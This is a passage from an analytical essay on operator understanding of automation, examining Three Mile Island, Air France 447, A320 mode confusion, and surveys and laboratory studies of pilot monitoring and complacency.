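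The accident shows the harm that people can do when they misunderstand a process and have the authority to act on it. The Commission found that injection came on automatically and would have prevented the core damage, even with the relief valve stuck open, if the operators had left it running. The case gives little evidence about complacency toward automation, though people sometimes cite it as an example of too much faith in machines. The crew did trust an indicator light without understanding what it measured, but their main error was interfering with the injection.

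### Davis-Besse, 1977

Eighteen months earlier, on September 24, 1977, Derivan's crew at Davis-Besse had faced almost the same fault. Feedwater stopped, the relief valve opened and stuck open, the pressure fell, and the pressurizer level rose. They too cut back the injection. According to Derivan, five licensed operators were involved in that decision and none objected. But after about 20 minutes Derivan realized what was happening, the crew closed the block valve, and the plant suffered no serious damage.

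Understanding partly explains the different outcomes at the two plants, since closing the valve after 20 minutes at Three Mile Island would also have prevented the accident. But the Davis-Besse crew had no better training, and they began with the same mistake. Derivan also recalls that even after they understood why the level was so high, they were reluctant to restart injection because doing so still went against the gauge reading and their training.

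The Davis-Besse reactor was also running at only 9 percent power. If decay heat just after shutdown is about 6 percent of a reactor's previous output, Davis-Besse's would have been roughly 0.5 percent of full power, compared with 5.8 percent at Three Mile Island. With a tenth of the heat, the water boils away much more slowly, so the crew had far more room for error. A B&W engineer wrote in an internal memo that at full power it was "quite possible, perhaps probable" that the core would have been uncovered. Because the two plants differed in both power and diagnosis, nobody can say how much each difference contributed to the good outcome at Davis-Besse.

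The crew at Three Mile Island could have learned from the event. The B&W engineer urged that operators be given clear instructions, an NRC official pointed out the likely mistake in January 1978, and an engineer at the Tennessee Valley Authority, another utility, analyzed the combination of rising level and falling pressure. The Kemeny Commission found that none of this reached the plants' operators before the accident. The control room crew had not anticipated the failure, although a few engineers elsewhere had nearly predicted it.

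### Was it operator error?

Other investigations had concluded that the fundamental cause was operator error, since the accident would have been minor if the crew had kept the emergency cooling on. The Kemeny Commission agreed that the accident would then have been minor, and that inappropriate operator action was the main reason an incident became a serious accident, but it rejected operator error as the fundamental cause. It attributed the operators' actions to poor training, confusing procedures, the failure to pass on earlier lessons and a badly designed control room, and it held the utility, its suppliers and the NRC responsible for these deficiencies. It thought they made an accident like this "eventually inevitable."

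Derivan thinks this still understates B&W's responsibility. He sees the root cause as B&W's failure to understand how its own reactor would respond to a leak at the top of the pressurizer, which led it to train operators incorrectly. He suspects that both the Kemeny and Rogovin investigators saw this and chose not to say it, partly because a lawsuit between the plant's owner and B&W was coming and partly because saying so would have raised doubts about other reactors. He offers no document to support this, and the Kemeny report does state that the lack of understanding behind the operators' actions also existed within the NRC, the utility and its suppliers. His evidence about the training is much stronger. About a dozen operators at two plants made the same decision for the same reason, which is hard to explain as individual carelessness.

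A company can replace careless operators. But if the operators correctly applied a wrong model, their replacements will do the same until someone changes the model or makes the procedures less dependent on it.

### Procedures that do not require a diagnosis

The Kemeny Commission wanted operators to understand the plant thoroughly. In a separate statement, one of its members, the nuclear engineer Thomas Pigford, focused instead on the written procedures. He pointed out that operators had to follow them closely, yet the procedures gave no step-by-step way to identify a problem from the control room readings. Lochbaum (2016) writes in *Severe Accident Management Guidelines for Nuclear Plants* that procedures before the accident required workers to diagnose the cause first so they would know which steps to follow. A crew that misdiagnosed the cause would then follow the wrong instructions.

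After the accident, the industry moved toward procedures based on symptoms, or on the few functions that keep a reactor safe, such as cooling the core. One such instruction might tell operators to keep injection at full flow whenever temperature and pressure show that the coolant is close to boiling, regardless of the pressurizer level. At Three Mile Island, the pressure was falling while the temperature stayed constant, so a crew following this instruction would have left the pumps on. They would have done the same for a cracked pipe or a leaking seal. The core needs water in all these cases, and the crew can look for the leak once the core is covered. Operators in the chemical plant follow the same reasoning when they flood the overheating vessel before finding out which part has failed.

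*Methods for review and evaluation of emergency procedure guidelines*, a technical report on the new approach, finds it promising in theory but raises the concern that quite different accidents can look alike to operators who watch only a limited number of functions or symptoms. A response that suits one accident might not suit another.

Instructions based on symptoms still require someone to know the plant well enough to choose symptoms that track the real danger. The crew at Three Mile Island responded promptly to a symptom, pressurizer level, but it was the wrong one. The necessary understanding can now come from engineers with months to think, and not only from the four men on shift at 4 a.m. Such instructions can also fail when operators distrust the reading. The crew had an instruction to close the block valve when the drain pipe reached 130°F, which required no diagnosis, but they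 did not follow it because they had stopped believing the reading meant anything.

### What accident inquiries can show

Inquiries are good at reconstructing how an accident unfolded. The Kemeny Commission took more than 150 formal depositions and had data from a recorder that B&W had installed temporarily during the plant's start-up and never removed, so some memories can be checked against measurements. Zewe recalled a drain-pipe temperature of around 230°F, but the recorded temperature reached 285°F. What the operators were thinking can't be checked this way, and Frederick's two explanations for closing the block valve suggest how uncertain testimony about it can be.

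Hindsight is a bigger problem. The Commission wrote that falling pressure and a constant temperature "should have clearly alerted the operators" to the leak. These signs look clear to a reader who already knows about the valve, but the operators had to pick them out from more than 100 alarms, with some important indicators on the back of the control panel and an alarm printer running more than an hour behind. A list of missed clues leaves out all the other readings that seemed equally important at the time. The Davis-Besse crew, who also missed the problem at first, provide a better standard than an investigator's judgment because they did not know the answer either.

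The Commission acknowledged that it had centered its investigation on one accident at one plant. Pigford complained that it still drew conclusions about the whole industry after questioning hardly anyone from companies that were not involved. It is hard to judge the value of operator understanding from such investigations, mainly because serious accidents attract far more inquiries than quiet recoveries do. Even if every crew in an accident misunderstood the plant, that would not show how often misunderstanding leads to an accident, because many crews may misunderstand a fault without having one. This happened to a crew at Davis-Besse, and the incident might have attracted little attention if the Three Mile Island accident had not followed.

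## The Air France 447 investigation

In the early hours of June 1, 2009, an Airbus A330 flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris lost its airspeed readings over the Atlantic. The autopilot disconnected, and less than five minutes later the aircraft hit the sea, killing all 228 people on board. Crews on at least thirteen earlier flights had met much the same fault and kept control. Investigators could therefore compare this crew with others who also had to respond without hindsight, just as the Davis-Besse incident allowed a comparison for Three Mile Island.

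The BEA, France's air accident investigation authority, recovered the flight recorders from the seabed in 2011. Its *Final Report On the accident on 1st June 2009* (2012) uses their data to reconstruct what the pilots said, how they moved the controls and most of what their displays showed. The recorders did not store the speed shown on the right-hand display, in front of the pilot who was flying.

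### Airspeed, stalls and control laws

An airliner measures its speed with pitot probes, small forward-facing tubes in which the oncoming air builds up pressure. Other sensors measure the pressure of the surrounding air, and computers calculate the speed, which is roughly proportional to the square root of the difference between the two pressures. Electric heaters protect the probes, but at high altitude ice crystals can enter a tube faster than the heater can clear them. In an example from the BEA, an A330 is cruising at 272 knots when its displayed speed drops to 97 knots because the measured pressure difference has fallen to about an eighth of its true value. The ice generally clears within a minute or two.

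The A330 has three airspeed probes, which feed three independent systems. If one airspeed reading differs too much from the other two, the flight control computers discard it. This works when a single probe fails, but ice crystals can block all three at nearly the same time, leaving the computers with no reliable reading.

The pilots' side-sticks send electrical signals to these computers, which move the control surfaces according to a set of rules called a control law. The usual one, normal law, imposes limits, including one on the angle of attack, the wing angle that MCAS responded to. Too large an angle stalls the wing, and pilots recover by lowering the nose. Under normal law, the A330 will not stall even if a pilot holds the stick fully back.

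When the computers reject the airspeeds, they switch to a version of alternate law. Pulling the stick back has much the same effect as before, but the aircraft responds differently when the stick is moved sideways, and it no longer has protection against a high angle of attack. The pilots have only a stall warning, a voice repeating "stall" followed by a cricket sound. In cruise, the warning comes on when the angle is about 1.5 degrees above normal. The cockpit does not display the angle.

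The stall warning also stops when all three measured speeds are below 60 knots, because the computers then ignore the angle-of-attack sensors, which need enough airflow to work. The designers wanted to prevent false alarms, but an aircraft can be so deeply stalled that the warning stops. In van Paassen and colleagues' terms, this is a design-induced failure, like the thermometer hanging above the liquid in the half-empty vessel.

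### From disconnection to impact

The captain had gone to rest at about 2:02 a.m., leaving two copilots in the cockpit. The pilot flying, in the right-hand seat, had 807 hours on this type of aircraft, and his colleague on the left had 4,479.

At 2:10:05 the autopilot disconnected with a loud alarm, and the pilot flying said "I have the controls." The speed on the left-hand display fell from about 275 knots to 60. A gust had started the aircraft rolling to the right. The pilot flying corrected the roll with large sideways stick movements and also pulled back, raising the nose from about 2.5 degrees in cruise to 11 degrees within ten seconds. The stall warning sounded twice, each time for less than a second. Eleven seconds after the disconnection, the other pilot said "we've lost the speeds" and then "alternate law protections." At least one of them had therefore detected the fault and named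 the change in flight control law, but neither called for the unreliable-airspeed procedure, whose first steps would have set the nose at about 5 degrees with a matching thrust.

The pilot on the left read out warning messages in no clear order. He then noticed that the aircraft was climbing and asked his colleague several times to descend. The pilot flying lowered the nose somewhat, but the aircraft kept climbing past 37,000 feet. After 29 seconds, the left-hand display showed the correct speed again, 223 knots, which was about 50 knots slower than before. By 2:10:49, the nose was pitched up just over 6 degrees and the rolling had stopped.

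Two seconds later the stall warning came on again and continued for 54 seconds. The pilot flying set full thrust and pulled the nose up. The airframe began to vibrate, probably because the airflow over the wing was breaking up. About 15 seconds into the warning, all three airspeed readings agreed at 185 knots, so the fault that had started the emergency was over. The aircraft peaked at about 38,000 feet with an angle of attack of 16 degrees. AVweb's *Air France Flight 447 Final Report* notes that the pilots never mentioned the warning, the vibration or a stall. The full thrust setting suggests that the pilot flying thought the aircraft needed more speed or height, but he does not seem to have believed that the wing was stalling.

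The captain came back at 2:11:42, having missed almost a minute of continuous stall warning. Within seconds, the measured speeds dropped so low that they became invalid, and the warning stopped. By then the aircraft was falling at about 10,000 feet a minute, with an angle of attack above 40 degrees and its engines near full power.

At 2:12:02 the pilot flying said "I have no more displays," and his colleague said they had no valid indications. About 15 seconds later the pilot flying pushed the nose down. The angle of attack decreased, the speeds became valid, and the stall warning sounded again. To anyone who did not know about the 60-knot cut-off, the correct action would have appeared to cause the alarm. But on two of the ten occasions when the warning returned after the captain came in, the pilot flying was pulling the nose up.

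The crew knew they were losing height, because at 2:13:32 the pilot flying said they were about to reach 10,000 feet. Soon afterwards both copilots were moving their sticks at the same time. When the recordings end at 2:14:28, the aircraft was descending at 10,912 feet a minute with its nose 16 degrees above the horizon. Its ground speed was 107 knots, or about 10,800 feet a minute, so it was falling about as fast as it was moving forward.

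### Why nobody identified the stall

The BEA set up a group of pilots, a doctor and a cognitive scientist to study the crew's behavior. The group asked whether another crew would have acted the same way in that situation.

Part of the group's explanation is surprise and workload. When an anomaly does not fit people's understanding of a situation, they have to rebuild that understanding, which is slow and takes up most of their attention. The group also cited laboratory studies in which busy people failed to register alarms, especially rare ones that conflicted with what they could see. This may explain how three pilots could hear a voice saying "stall" and not discuss it, but the pilots could not be interviewed, and the argument relies on experiments with other people.

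The BEA's account of pilot training suggests another reason for the silence. All three pilots had practiced flying with unreliable airspeed in a simulator within the previous 15 months. In that exercise the fault appeared shortly after takeoff, the aircraft stayed in normal law and no alarm went off. On flight 447 it appeared in cruise, with a change of law and many messages on the screen. The briefing listed the stall warning among the things that would help a crew, but the first two warnings on this flight lasted less than a second each, and a pilot could easily have dismissed them as part of the fault.

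The displays were misleading in several ways. No message indicated that the probes had iced up. An arrow on the speed scale shows the speed predicted for ten seconds ahead, and the BEA calculated that on the right-hand side it indicated an acceleration, possibly a large one, at around the time the long stall warning began. The flight director, a pair of bars that guides the pilot's steering, disappeared and came back several times. The procedure for unreliable airspeed requires the crew to switch it off, but nobody did. From 2:10:47 to 2:11:40, during nearly all of the long warning, the flight director's target was a climb of 1,400 feet a minute. A pilot who followed the bars as the aircraft began to sink would have pulled the nose up.

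Pilots also learn to fear flying too fast, which could break up some older aircraft. The BEA considered this much less dangerous on modern ones. A pilot who took the vibration and the arrow as signs of excessive speed would have reduced thrust and kept the nose high. The thrust levers were at idle by 2:12:02, which fits this explanation but does not prove it.

The two copilots also did not work well together. Under Air France's rules, the captain's deputy flew from the right-hand seat and made the decisions, which on this flight put the less experienced man in charge. Regulations required no special training for two copilots flying without the captain. The other pilot saw the climb and objected. He took the controls once, at 2:11:37, but the pilot flying took them back almost immediately, and neither announced what he was doing.

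### What other crews did

The BEA examined thirteen earlier cases of unreliable airspeed in cruise on the A330 and the similar A340, from five airlines. The autopilot disconnected by itself in every case, and the stall warning sounded in nine. The crews stayed within about 1,000 feet of their altitude except in five cases, when they chose to descend after a stall warning, once by 3,500 feet. No aircraft went outside its safe range of speed and altitude.

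These crews were not much better at diagnosis. Four did not identify the problem as unreliable airspeed, and the BEA found no sign that any of the thirteen had used the unreliable-airspeed procedure or even its memorized first steps. In a partly overlapping set of seventeen reports and statements, crews found the situation hard to analyze, and many thought the stall warning was inconsistent with everything else. Some saw no reason to use a procedure for "unreliable" airspeed because they were certain the speeds were wrong.

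The thirteen crews held the nose at its cruising angle or descended, waited, and recovered without a full diagnosis. The BEA's simulation of the first 50 seconds of the emergency on flight 447 showed that if the pilot flying had not touched the stick, the aircraft would have rolled slowly to the left, but its pitch and altitude would hardly have changed. As at Three Mile Island, most of the harm came from what the operators did in response to the initial failure.

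The BEA also looked at a fourteenth case, a 2003 flight by the Brazilian airline TAM, for which it had no crew report. Much like the pilot on flight 447, both pilots pulled back when the autopilot disconnected, one of them as far as the stick would go, and the nose rose to 13 degrees. But when the stall warning sounded, they pushed the nose down hard. The ride was violent, but their altitude varied by less than 600 feet.

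Thirteen cases are too few to show that the crew of flight 447 was unusually bad. If one such event in five led to a crash, a run of thirteen without a crash would still happen about 5 percent of the time. The sample also depends on which events airlines recorded well. The BEA left out several for lack of data, and Air France later found six more for which its pilots had never filed safety reports. The cases do show that a crew could survive this fault without understanding it, if someone kept the nose near its normal position.

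### Did the crew trust the automation too much?

Complacent trust in the autopilot had little to do with the crash. A loud alarm sounded when the autopilot disconnected, and the pilot flying took the controls at once. Nobody expected the autopilot to deal with the problem.

The reading fits the loss of stall protection better. In normal law a pilot can pull back fully without stalling, and a pilot used to that might keep the habit when the law changes. The other pilot had said "alternate law" aloud, but a pilot can know the name of a mode and still forget, in an emergency, that the aircraft can now stall. Nothing the pilot flying said shows whether he remembered this. He may also have trusted the flight director, which had come back on its own and looked normal.

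Flying skill was clearly a problem in the first minute. The turbulence was light, and according to the BEA's simulation, the climb resulted mainly from the pilot's stick movements. It is harder to say whether he had lost the skill through lack of practice or had never been taught it. The autopilot went on about four minutes after takeoff and stayed on for more than three and a half hours. He had flown 368 hours in the previous six months but made only 16 landings, and long flights give a pilot little practice in handling an aircraft at high altitude. All the stall exercises on his record were from his training for a different aircraft, the A320. Studies that measure pilots' skills over time are more useful on this question than a single accident.

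Poor handling does not explain why the pilot kept the nose up for most of the next three and a half minutes. By then the crew needed to recognize a stall, which in principle took only a basic knowledge of flight. When the captain walked in, the nose was up, the engines were near full power and the aircraft was falling at 10,000 feet a minute, a combination that hardly anything but a stall could produce. Knowledge of the automation would also have helped, since a pilot who knew that the stall warning could cut off would not have taken its silence as a good sign. But the crew had come to disbelieve their instruments, some of which had just been wrong, so they had no readings they trusted enough to reason from.

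Surprise is probably the best explanation for the first few seconds, and later simulator experiments test how much it impairs pilots. It cannot be the whole explanation, because the other crews were surprised too. The misleading cues matter more as the flight goes on, and none of the other causes explains why the captain, too, apparently never identified the stall, even though he had 10,988 flying hours and had once practiced a stall at 33,000 feet in a simulator.

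The failure on Flight 447 was also only partly unanticipated. Airbus had written a procedure for unreliable airspeed, and Air France had trained for it. Between May 2008 and March 2009, Air France pilots filed nine reports of such events, seven of which mentioned the stall warning. But nobody had prepared the crew for the next stage, a full stall at high altitude with a warning that came and went.

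### The dispute over responsibility

Air France had been asking Airbus about the icing since 2008. Airbus first replied that a newer model of probe was unlikely to help against ice crystals. In April 2009 it said tests by Thales, the probes' manufacturer, suggested the newer model did much better, and it offered Air France a trial. According to AVweb, work to replace the probes began on May 30, two days before the crash.

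The BEA does not assign blame, so that question went to the French courts. Investigating judges dismissed the case in 2019, but the Paris Court of Appeal sent it to trial in 2021. In April 2023 a lower court acquitted Air France and Airbus of involuntary manslaughter. Insurance Journal's *French Court Clears Air France, Airbus Over Rio-Paris Plane Crash* (2023) reports that the judge found four acts of negligence by Airbus and one by Air France. The judge found, for example, that Airbus should have had the older probes replaced and that Air France should have reminded its pilots of the earlier incidents, but held that a "probable causal link" was not enough for a criminal conviction. The prosecutors had reached a similar view by the end of the trial, but they appealed the acquittal.

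On May 21, 2026, the Court of Appeal convicted both companies. Cour d'appel de Paris (2026) gives the fine as 225,000 euros each, the maximum. The court explained its reasons in a separate document, *Les fautes retenues* (Cour d'appel de Paris, 2026). It faulted Airbus for:

- not giving crews a message that explained the origin of the failure;
- not introducing a stall recovery procedure before the accident;
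- rating the loss of the probes as "major" instead of "hazardous," which kept regulators from ordering changes to procedures and training and from grounding the aircraft;
- being slow to pass on what it knew to airlines.

The court faulted Air France for training that was missing or unsuited to the situation, and for making poor use of its own pilots' reports. It found that each fault contributed to the deaths indirectly but with certainty. It rejected Airbus's argument that only the pilots' mistakes had caused the accident. DW's *French court finds Airbus, Air France guilty in 2009 crash* (2026) quotes the court as holding the companies "solely and entirely responsible."

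The earlier flights support the court's view on training. All thirteen crews failed to use the procedure, so the fault is unlikely to lie with the individual pilots. The flights give less support to the claim of certainty, since those crews had also received too little preparation and did not crash. The court's reasoning about the stall procedure also has a gap. The court noted that, according to experts, the aircraft was still recoverable at 35,000 feet, and concluded that the procedure would have let the crew respond correctly. But the procedure helps only pilots who know they are stalling, or who have practiced it so often that they obey the warning even when they doubt it. The TAM crew pushed the nose down when the warning sounded, so it is realistic to expect pilots to obey the warning despite doubts, but this depends more on training than on a written procedure.

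Both companies said they would appeal to the Court of Cassation, France's highest court. In *AF447 Flight* (2026), Airbus objected that the conviction contradicts the 2019 dismissal, the 2023 acquittal and the prosecutors' earlier submissions. Insurance Journal's *Airbus, Air France Found Guilty of Manslaughter Over 2009 Atlantic Crash* (2026) reports that a lawyer for the families would not rule out another full trial if the high court finds fault with the verdict.

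## Mode confusion in surveys, incident reports and accidents

The pilots of Air France flight 447 may have forgotten that their aircraft had lost its stall protection. Pilots lose track of what their automation is doing much more often than they crash, so surveys and incident reports can add to the evidence from accident investigations.

### How modes work

A mode is a setting that determines what an automatic system controls and how it interprets a command. Suppose the controller in the chemical plant can hold either a temperature or a valve position. If an operator enters 80, the controller holds the temperature at 80 °C in temperature mode but holds the valve 80 percent open in valve mode. Mode confusion occurs when an operator believes the system is in one mode and it is actually in another. If the operator believes the controller is in temperature mode when it is in valve mode, nothing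 is controlling the temperature, even though no equipment has broken.

Automation can also change modes without a command from the operator, for example when it reaches a target. BEA (2021) describes an approach to Toulon on which the crew had earlier set an altitude of 1,900 feet. As the aircraft neared that altitude, the autopilot switched to a mode that captures it, without the crew noticing. The aircraft was already about 500 feet too high and needed to keep descending, but at 1,900 feet the autopilot switched again, to a mode that holds that altitude.

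An automation surprise occurs when people notice that the automation is not doing what they expected. Mode confusion often leads to such a surprise, but it is more dangerous when pilots never notice the mismatch.

### Air Inter 148

On January 20, 1992, Air Inter flight 148, an Airbus A320, flew into a mountain near Strasbourg, killing 87 of the 96 people on board. The French Commission of Investigation's *Official Report into the accident on 20 January 1992 near Mont Sainte-Odile* (1993) concentrated on why the aircraft descended about four times too fast.

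A320 pilots could set a descent as either an angle or a vertical speed, using the same knob and display window for both. A separate button switched between the two modes. In vertical speed mode, the window showed the rate in hundreds of feet per minute.

| | Angle mode | Vertical speed mode |
|---|---:|---:|
| Window shows | -3.3 | -33 |
| Meaning | 3.3 degrees down | 3,300 feet a minute down |
| Descent rate at 140 knots | about 820 feet a minute | 3,300 feet a minute |
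| Height lost in 45 seconds at that rate | about 610 feet | about 2,480 feet |

The rate in angle mode is the ground speed multiplied by the tangent of the angle. At 140 knots an aircraft covers about 14,200 feet a minute, and the tangent of 3.3 degrees is about 0.058.

The crew changed their planned approach late. The captain briefed a descent angle of 3.3 degrees, then flew the turns in heading mode, which the A320 paired with vertical speed mode. The last turn left the aircraft out of position, so the pilots had little time to line it up, extend the flaps and landing gear, and start down. They began the descent at the right place, 11 nautical miles from the radio beacon. According to the FAA's *Airbus A320-111*, the aircraft hit the mountain about 45 seconds later.

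The recorders did not store the selected mode, so the investigators had to infer it. The steepest angle the panel accepted, 9.9 degrees, would have produced a descent of only about 3,050 feet a minute. The aircraft descended at 3,300, so the autopilot was almost certainly in vertical speed mode.

The Commission's chapter *Direct causes of the accident* (1993) calls two explanations "quite probable." The captain may have thought he was in angle mode because he had forgotten to press the mode button or had pressed an identical one nearby that switched an altitude display to meters. Or he may have known he was in vertical speed mode but dialed in the briefed number from memory, misunderstanding what it meant in that mode. The Commission considered a fault in the control panel very improbable.

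Under both explanations, neither pilot noticed the steep descent in time. The pilots were concentrating on lining up with the runway. The captain extended the airbrakes 28 seconds before impact, presumably because the speed was rising, but apparently did not ask why. Seven weeks earlier, he had noticed another A320 descending at 5,000 feet a minute and had overridden the autopilot, so he could recognize an excessive descent when he was watching for one.

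The captain had 8,806 flying hours but only 162 on the A320, and the copilot had 61 on it. Inexperience may have made the slip more likely, but to catch it they mainly needed to know the aircraft's current state, which their displays showed. A ground proximity alarm might also have saved them, even if they understood nothing about modes. The aircraft did not have one. France did not require it, and Air Inter had decided against it after trials in the 1970s produced many false alarms.

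After the accident, Airbus added two zeros to the display, so that a vertical speed of 3,300 feet a minute appears as "-3300" and no longer looks like an angle. A pilot can still forget which mode is active.

### Asiana 214 and the 737 MAX

On July 6, 2013, Asiana flight 214, a Boeing 777, was too high on its approach to San Francisco. The pilot flying selected a mode that he apparently expected to bring the aircraft down faster, but it began to climb because the altitude target was above it. He disconnected the autopilot and pulled the thrust levers to idle, and the autothrottle went into a "hold" mode. He expected the autothrottle to keep the aircraft from getting too slow, but in this mode it no longer controlled speed. The speed fell more than 30 knots below its target, the tail struck a seawall, and three passengers died. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) found that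 the crew had mismanaged the descent, unintentionally deactivated automatic speed control and failed to monitor the speed. It also found that Boeing's documentation and Asiana's training had described these complex systems inadequately, making a mode error more likely. Boeing disputed that the automation had contributed to the accident.

The crew of the Lion Air 737 MAX that crashed in October 2018 could not have learned from their manuals what MCAS did, because Boeing had left it out. Indonesian investigators found that this omission made it harder for the crew to respond. The investigators also cited MCAS's reliance on a single sensor, a badly calibrated replacement sensor, and Boeing's mistaken assumptions about how pilots would react. But a different crew had flown the same aircraft with the same fault the day before. They switched off the electric trim and reached their destination without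 knowing that MCAS existed.

Boeing had told airlines about MCAS before the Ethiopian Airlines aircraft crashed in March 2019. That crew also switched off the electric trim, but they were flying too fast to correct the trim by hand. They turned the power back on, and MCAS pushed the nose down again. Ethiopian investigators attributed the crash to MCAS's repeated commands. The NTSB agreed that MCAS played a central part but objected that the Ethiopian report gave too little attention to how the crew had handled the aircraft. Pilots clearly needed to be told about MCAS, but the Ethiopian crash suggests that telling them was not enough.

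### What pilots know about their automation

Pilots in ordinary service have gaps in their knowledge too. Sarter and Woods, in *Pilot Interaction with Cockpit Automation*, asked airline pilots to describe incidents with the flight management system, the computer that can guide an aircraft along a programmed route. They also watched pilots training to move to aircraft with these systems. Training gave pilots enough knowledge to make the system work, especially in standard situations, but mode changes they had not commanded still surprised them.

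These reports helped Sarter and Woods design a simulator study, which they included in *Cognitive Engineering in Aerospace Application* (1993). Twenty airline pilots flew a scenario with events chosen to test what they knew about the automation and whether they could keep track of it. They managed routine tasks but had more trouble when something unusual happened and time was short. For instance, when they had to abandon a takeoff at low speed, most pulled back the thrust levers without disconnecting the autothrottle, which could have pushed the levers forward again.

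This is stronger evidence of a gap in usable knowledge than a survey can provide, because the researchers knew what the automation was doing and could see how each pilot responded. But the study was small and covered only one older system. It also does not show that teaching the pilots the missing facts would have improved their performance, since people can know a fact and fail to use it under pressure.

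In *Models of Automation Surprise*, De Boer and Dekker (2017) used a survey of 200 Dutch airline pilots to compare two explanations of automation surprise. Parasuraman and Manzey's explanation is that people trust automation too much and stop paying enough attention to it. Rankin, Woltjer and Field's is that people fit what they see into their current understanding until the mismatch becomes too large to ignore. De Boer and Dekker took the second explanation to imply that surprises happen mainly because people lack knowledge about the automation in the situation at hand.

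The survey asked pilots about the last time they had exclaimed something like "What is it doing now?" Of the 180 who described an event, 59 percent said it had not changed their trust in the system. Among those who said how the surprise came to light, 89 percent had discovered it themselves. Pilots could name several causes:

- system malfunction, 63 percent;
- wrong manual input, 24 percent;
- lack of knowledge about aircraft systems, 19 percent;
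- too much trust or complacency, 12 percent;
- lack of situational awareness, 8 percent.

De Boer and Dekker concluded that the results favored the explanation based on understanding. This is plausible, but the survey is a weak test of it. Their case depends heavily on treating most reported malfunctions as misunderstandings, on the grounds that certified aircraft seldom malfunction. Without that step, lack of knowledge is only somewhat more common than excessive trust. Their statistical tests on trust and discovery show only that the answers were not spread evenly across the options, which many other explanations would also predict.

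The 89 percent figure is also hard to interpret, because a pilot who never noticed a problem could not report it. De Boer and Dekker acknowledge that self-reports may be unreliable, and that pilots might protect their self-esteem by remembering that they solved the problem themselves. Complacency is especially difficult to measure this way, since people may not know what they failed to check.

### The 2013 working group

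The US Flight Deck Automation Working Group, a joint government and industry group, examined a wider range of evidence. Its 34 members used worldwide data from accidents, incidents and normal flights, as well as interviews with manufacturers, airlines and training organizations, according to the business aviation association NBAA (2014). The group's 2013 report, *Operational Use of Flight Path Management Systems*, identified the complexity of systems and operations as an underlying theme, along with concerns that pilots were losing knowledge and skills.

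The group found that pilots still had trouble selecting, tracking and understanding autopilot modes. It wrote of errors with flight management systems that "it has not been possible to mitigate them completely through training," although it thought training could be improved. The group combined several kinds of data, so this finding is less vulnerable to the weaknesses of any one source. But it does not prove that better training would fail, because the problems may have persisted due to poor training.

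### How often it happens

Estimates of how often automation surprises occur depend greatly on what researchers count. De Boer and Hurts, in *Automation surprise*, estimated from the Dutch survey that each pilot has about three a year, or roughly one in every 110 flights at the median of 28 flights a month. About nine in ten surprises did not put the aircraft into an undesired state, and only one pilot reported damage. If one surprise in ten is serious enough to report, a pilot would have a reportable one about every three years.

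The Air Inter investigators estimated the frequency of a much narrower event, in which a crew makes an error like the one suspected on flight 148 and does not detect it for some time. From reported incidents, they put it at about once in 100,000 flying hours, which would imply about 14 such events in the 1.4 million hours that A320s had flown by the end of 1992. If a pilot flies 700 hours a year, the Dutch figure works out to about one surprise every 230 hours, several hundred times as often. Both estimates can be right, because most surprises are brief and harmless.

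The Commission of Investigation warned that its figure was probably too low, because reporting systems always underestimate how often a problem occurs. Crews may not notice an error, may not think it worth reporting, or may describe it in a way that hides its cause. The captain of flight 148 had reported his earlier steep descent, but neither the airline nor the manufacturer could explain it.

Trends are just as hard to establish. In AeroSafety World (2008), the working group said that incident reports suggested crews were still having problems with automation despite major improvements in design and training. Continuing reports can show that a problem persists, but determining whether it has become rarer per flight also requires knowing the number of flights and the share of events that pilots report.

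These records leave out uneventful flights, because a pilot who anticipates a mode change has nothing to report. This is their most important omission for judging the value of understanding. To find out whether knowledge prevents surprises, researchers would need to measure it in pilots who were surprised and in comparable pilots who were not, rather than just ask surprised pilots what went wrong.

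### Better training or better design?

De Boer and Dekker think using terms such as "complacency" blames the operator without explaining anything, and they want more attention to the complexity of the system. The Air Inter investigators also favored redesign. In their *Recommendations relating to the ergonomics of the aircraft-crew interface* (1993), they accepted that the crew had monitored the aircraft poorly, but thought such lapses could recur "whatever the level of training may be." However, they could not show that the panel's layout had caused the accident.

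The case for redesign is strong where a confusion is easy to remove. Adding two zeros to a display helps every pilot, including one who is tired or new to the aircraft, without relying on anyone to remember a lesson. Training is a poor way to stop people from confusing two numbers that look almost the same. The case for training is stronger in Asiana 214, because the pilot misunderstood what the autothrottle would do, though a design that always protected against low speed would have made that misunderstanding harmless.

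Pilots may still need to know just as much, because designers can remove only the confusions they have thought of or discovered, and testing may not reveal the rest. Before regulators approved the A320, observers recorded 97 crew errors during 50 test flights and 20 simulator sessions, but attributed none to crews misunderstanding the autopilot modes because of the new cockpit design.

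## Experiments on monitoring reliable automation

Surveys and incident reports leave out failures that nobody noticed. In an experiment, the researcher plants the failures and can count the ones people miss.

Most experiments on monitoring use the same basic design. A participant works on several computer tasks at once while automation handles another. In a simple flight simulation, for example, the participant might track a target by hand and manage the fuel while the automation monitors the gauges. The automation deals with most abnormal readings but misses some, which the participant has to notice. Researchers compare how many of these missed readings participants catch under different conditions.

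### Complacency in the laboratory

Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993), in *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, used this design in two experiments with 40 participants and four 30-minute sessions. The automation's reliability, meaning the percentage of malfunctions it detected, stayed constant at a high or low level for some participants and switched between the two levels every 10 minutes for others. After about 20 minutes, participants in the constant-reliability group were catching substantially fewer of the automation's failures than those in the variable-reliability group.

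When watching the gauges was the only task, participants detected failures very efficiently, and the automation's reliability made no difference. They could evidently recognize a failure when they were looking for one. The poor results came from participants who had other tasks and probably looked at the gauges less once the automation seemed predictable. The sessions were too short to test Bainbridge's point about watching a dull display for long periods.

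"Complacency" may be too harsh a word for this. Someone with three tasks who finds that a machine handles one of them well has good reason to spend more time on the other two. The experiments show that people missed failures, but judging whether they checked too little would require knowing how often a sensible person would have checked.

The main comparison was also between steady and changing reliability, so it was only an indirect test of Bainbridge's prediction that people catch fewer failures when a machine has been very reliable. *Automation-induced complacency for monitoring highly reliable systems* (Bailey and Scerbo, 2007) tested the prediction more directly. In two studies, participants flew a simulated aircraft by hand while monitoring several displays for failures. Their monitoring got worse as the system became more reliable, and was severely impaired at realistic levels of reliability.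 It also got worse as they gained experience with the system, and was poorer on displays that took more thought to interpret.

Trust rose with reliability while monitoring declined. In *The Effects of Operator Trust, Complacency Potential, and Task Complexity on Monitoring*, a dissertation that appears to cover the same research, Bailey (2004) adds that people who reported trusting automation more and using it more often monitored less well overall. High reliability could cause both the greater trust and the poorer monitoring, because it gives people more reason to trust a system and less practice in spotting its failures. The results therefore do not prove that trust made people careless.

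### The first failure

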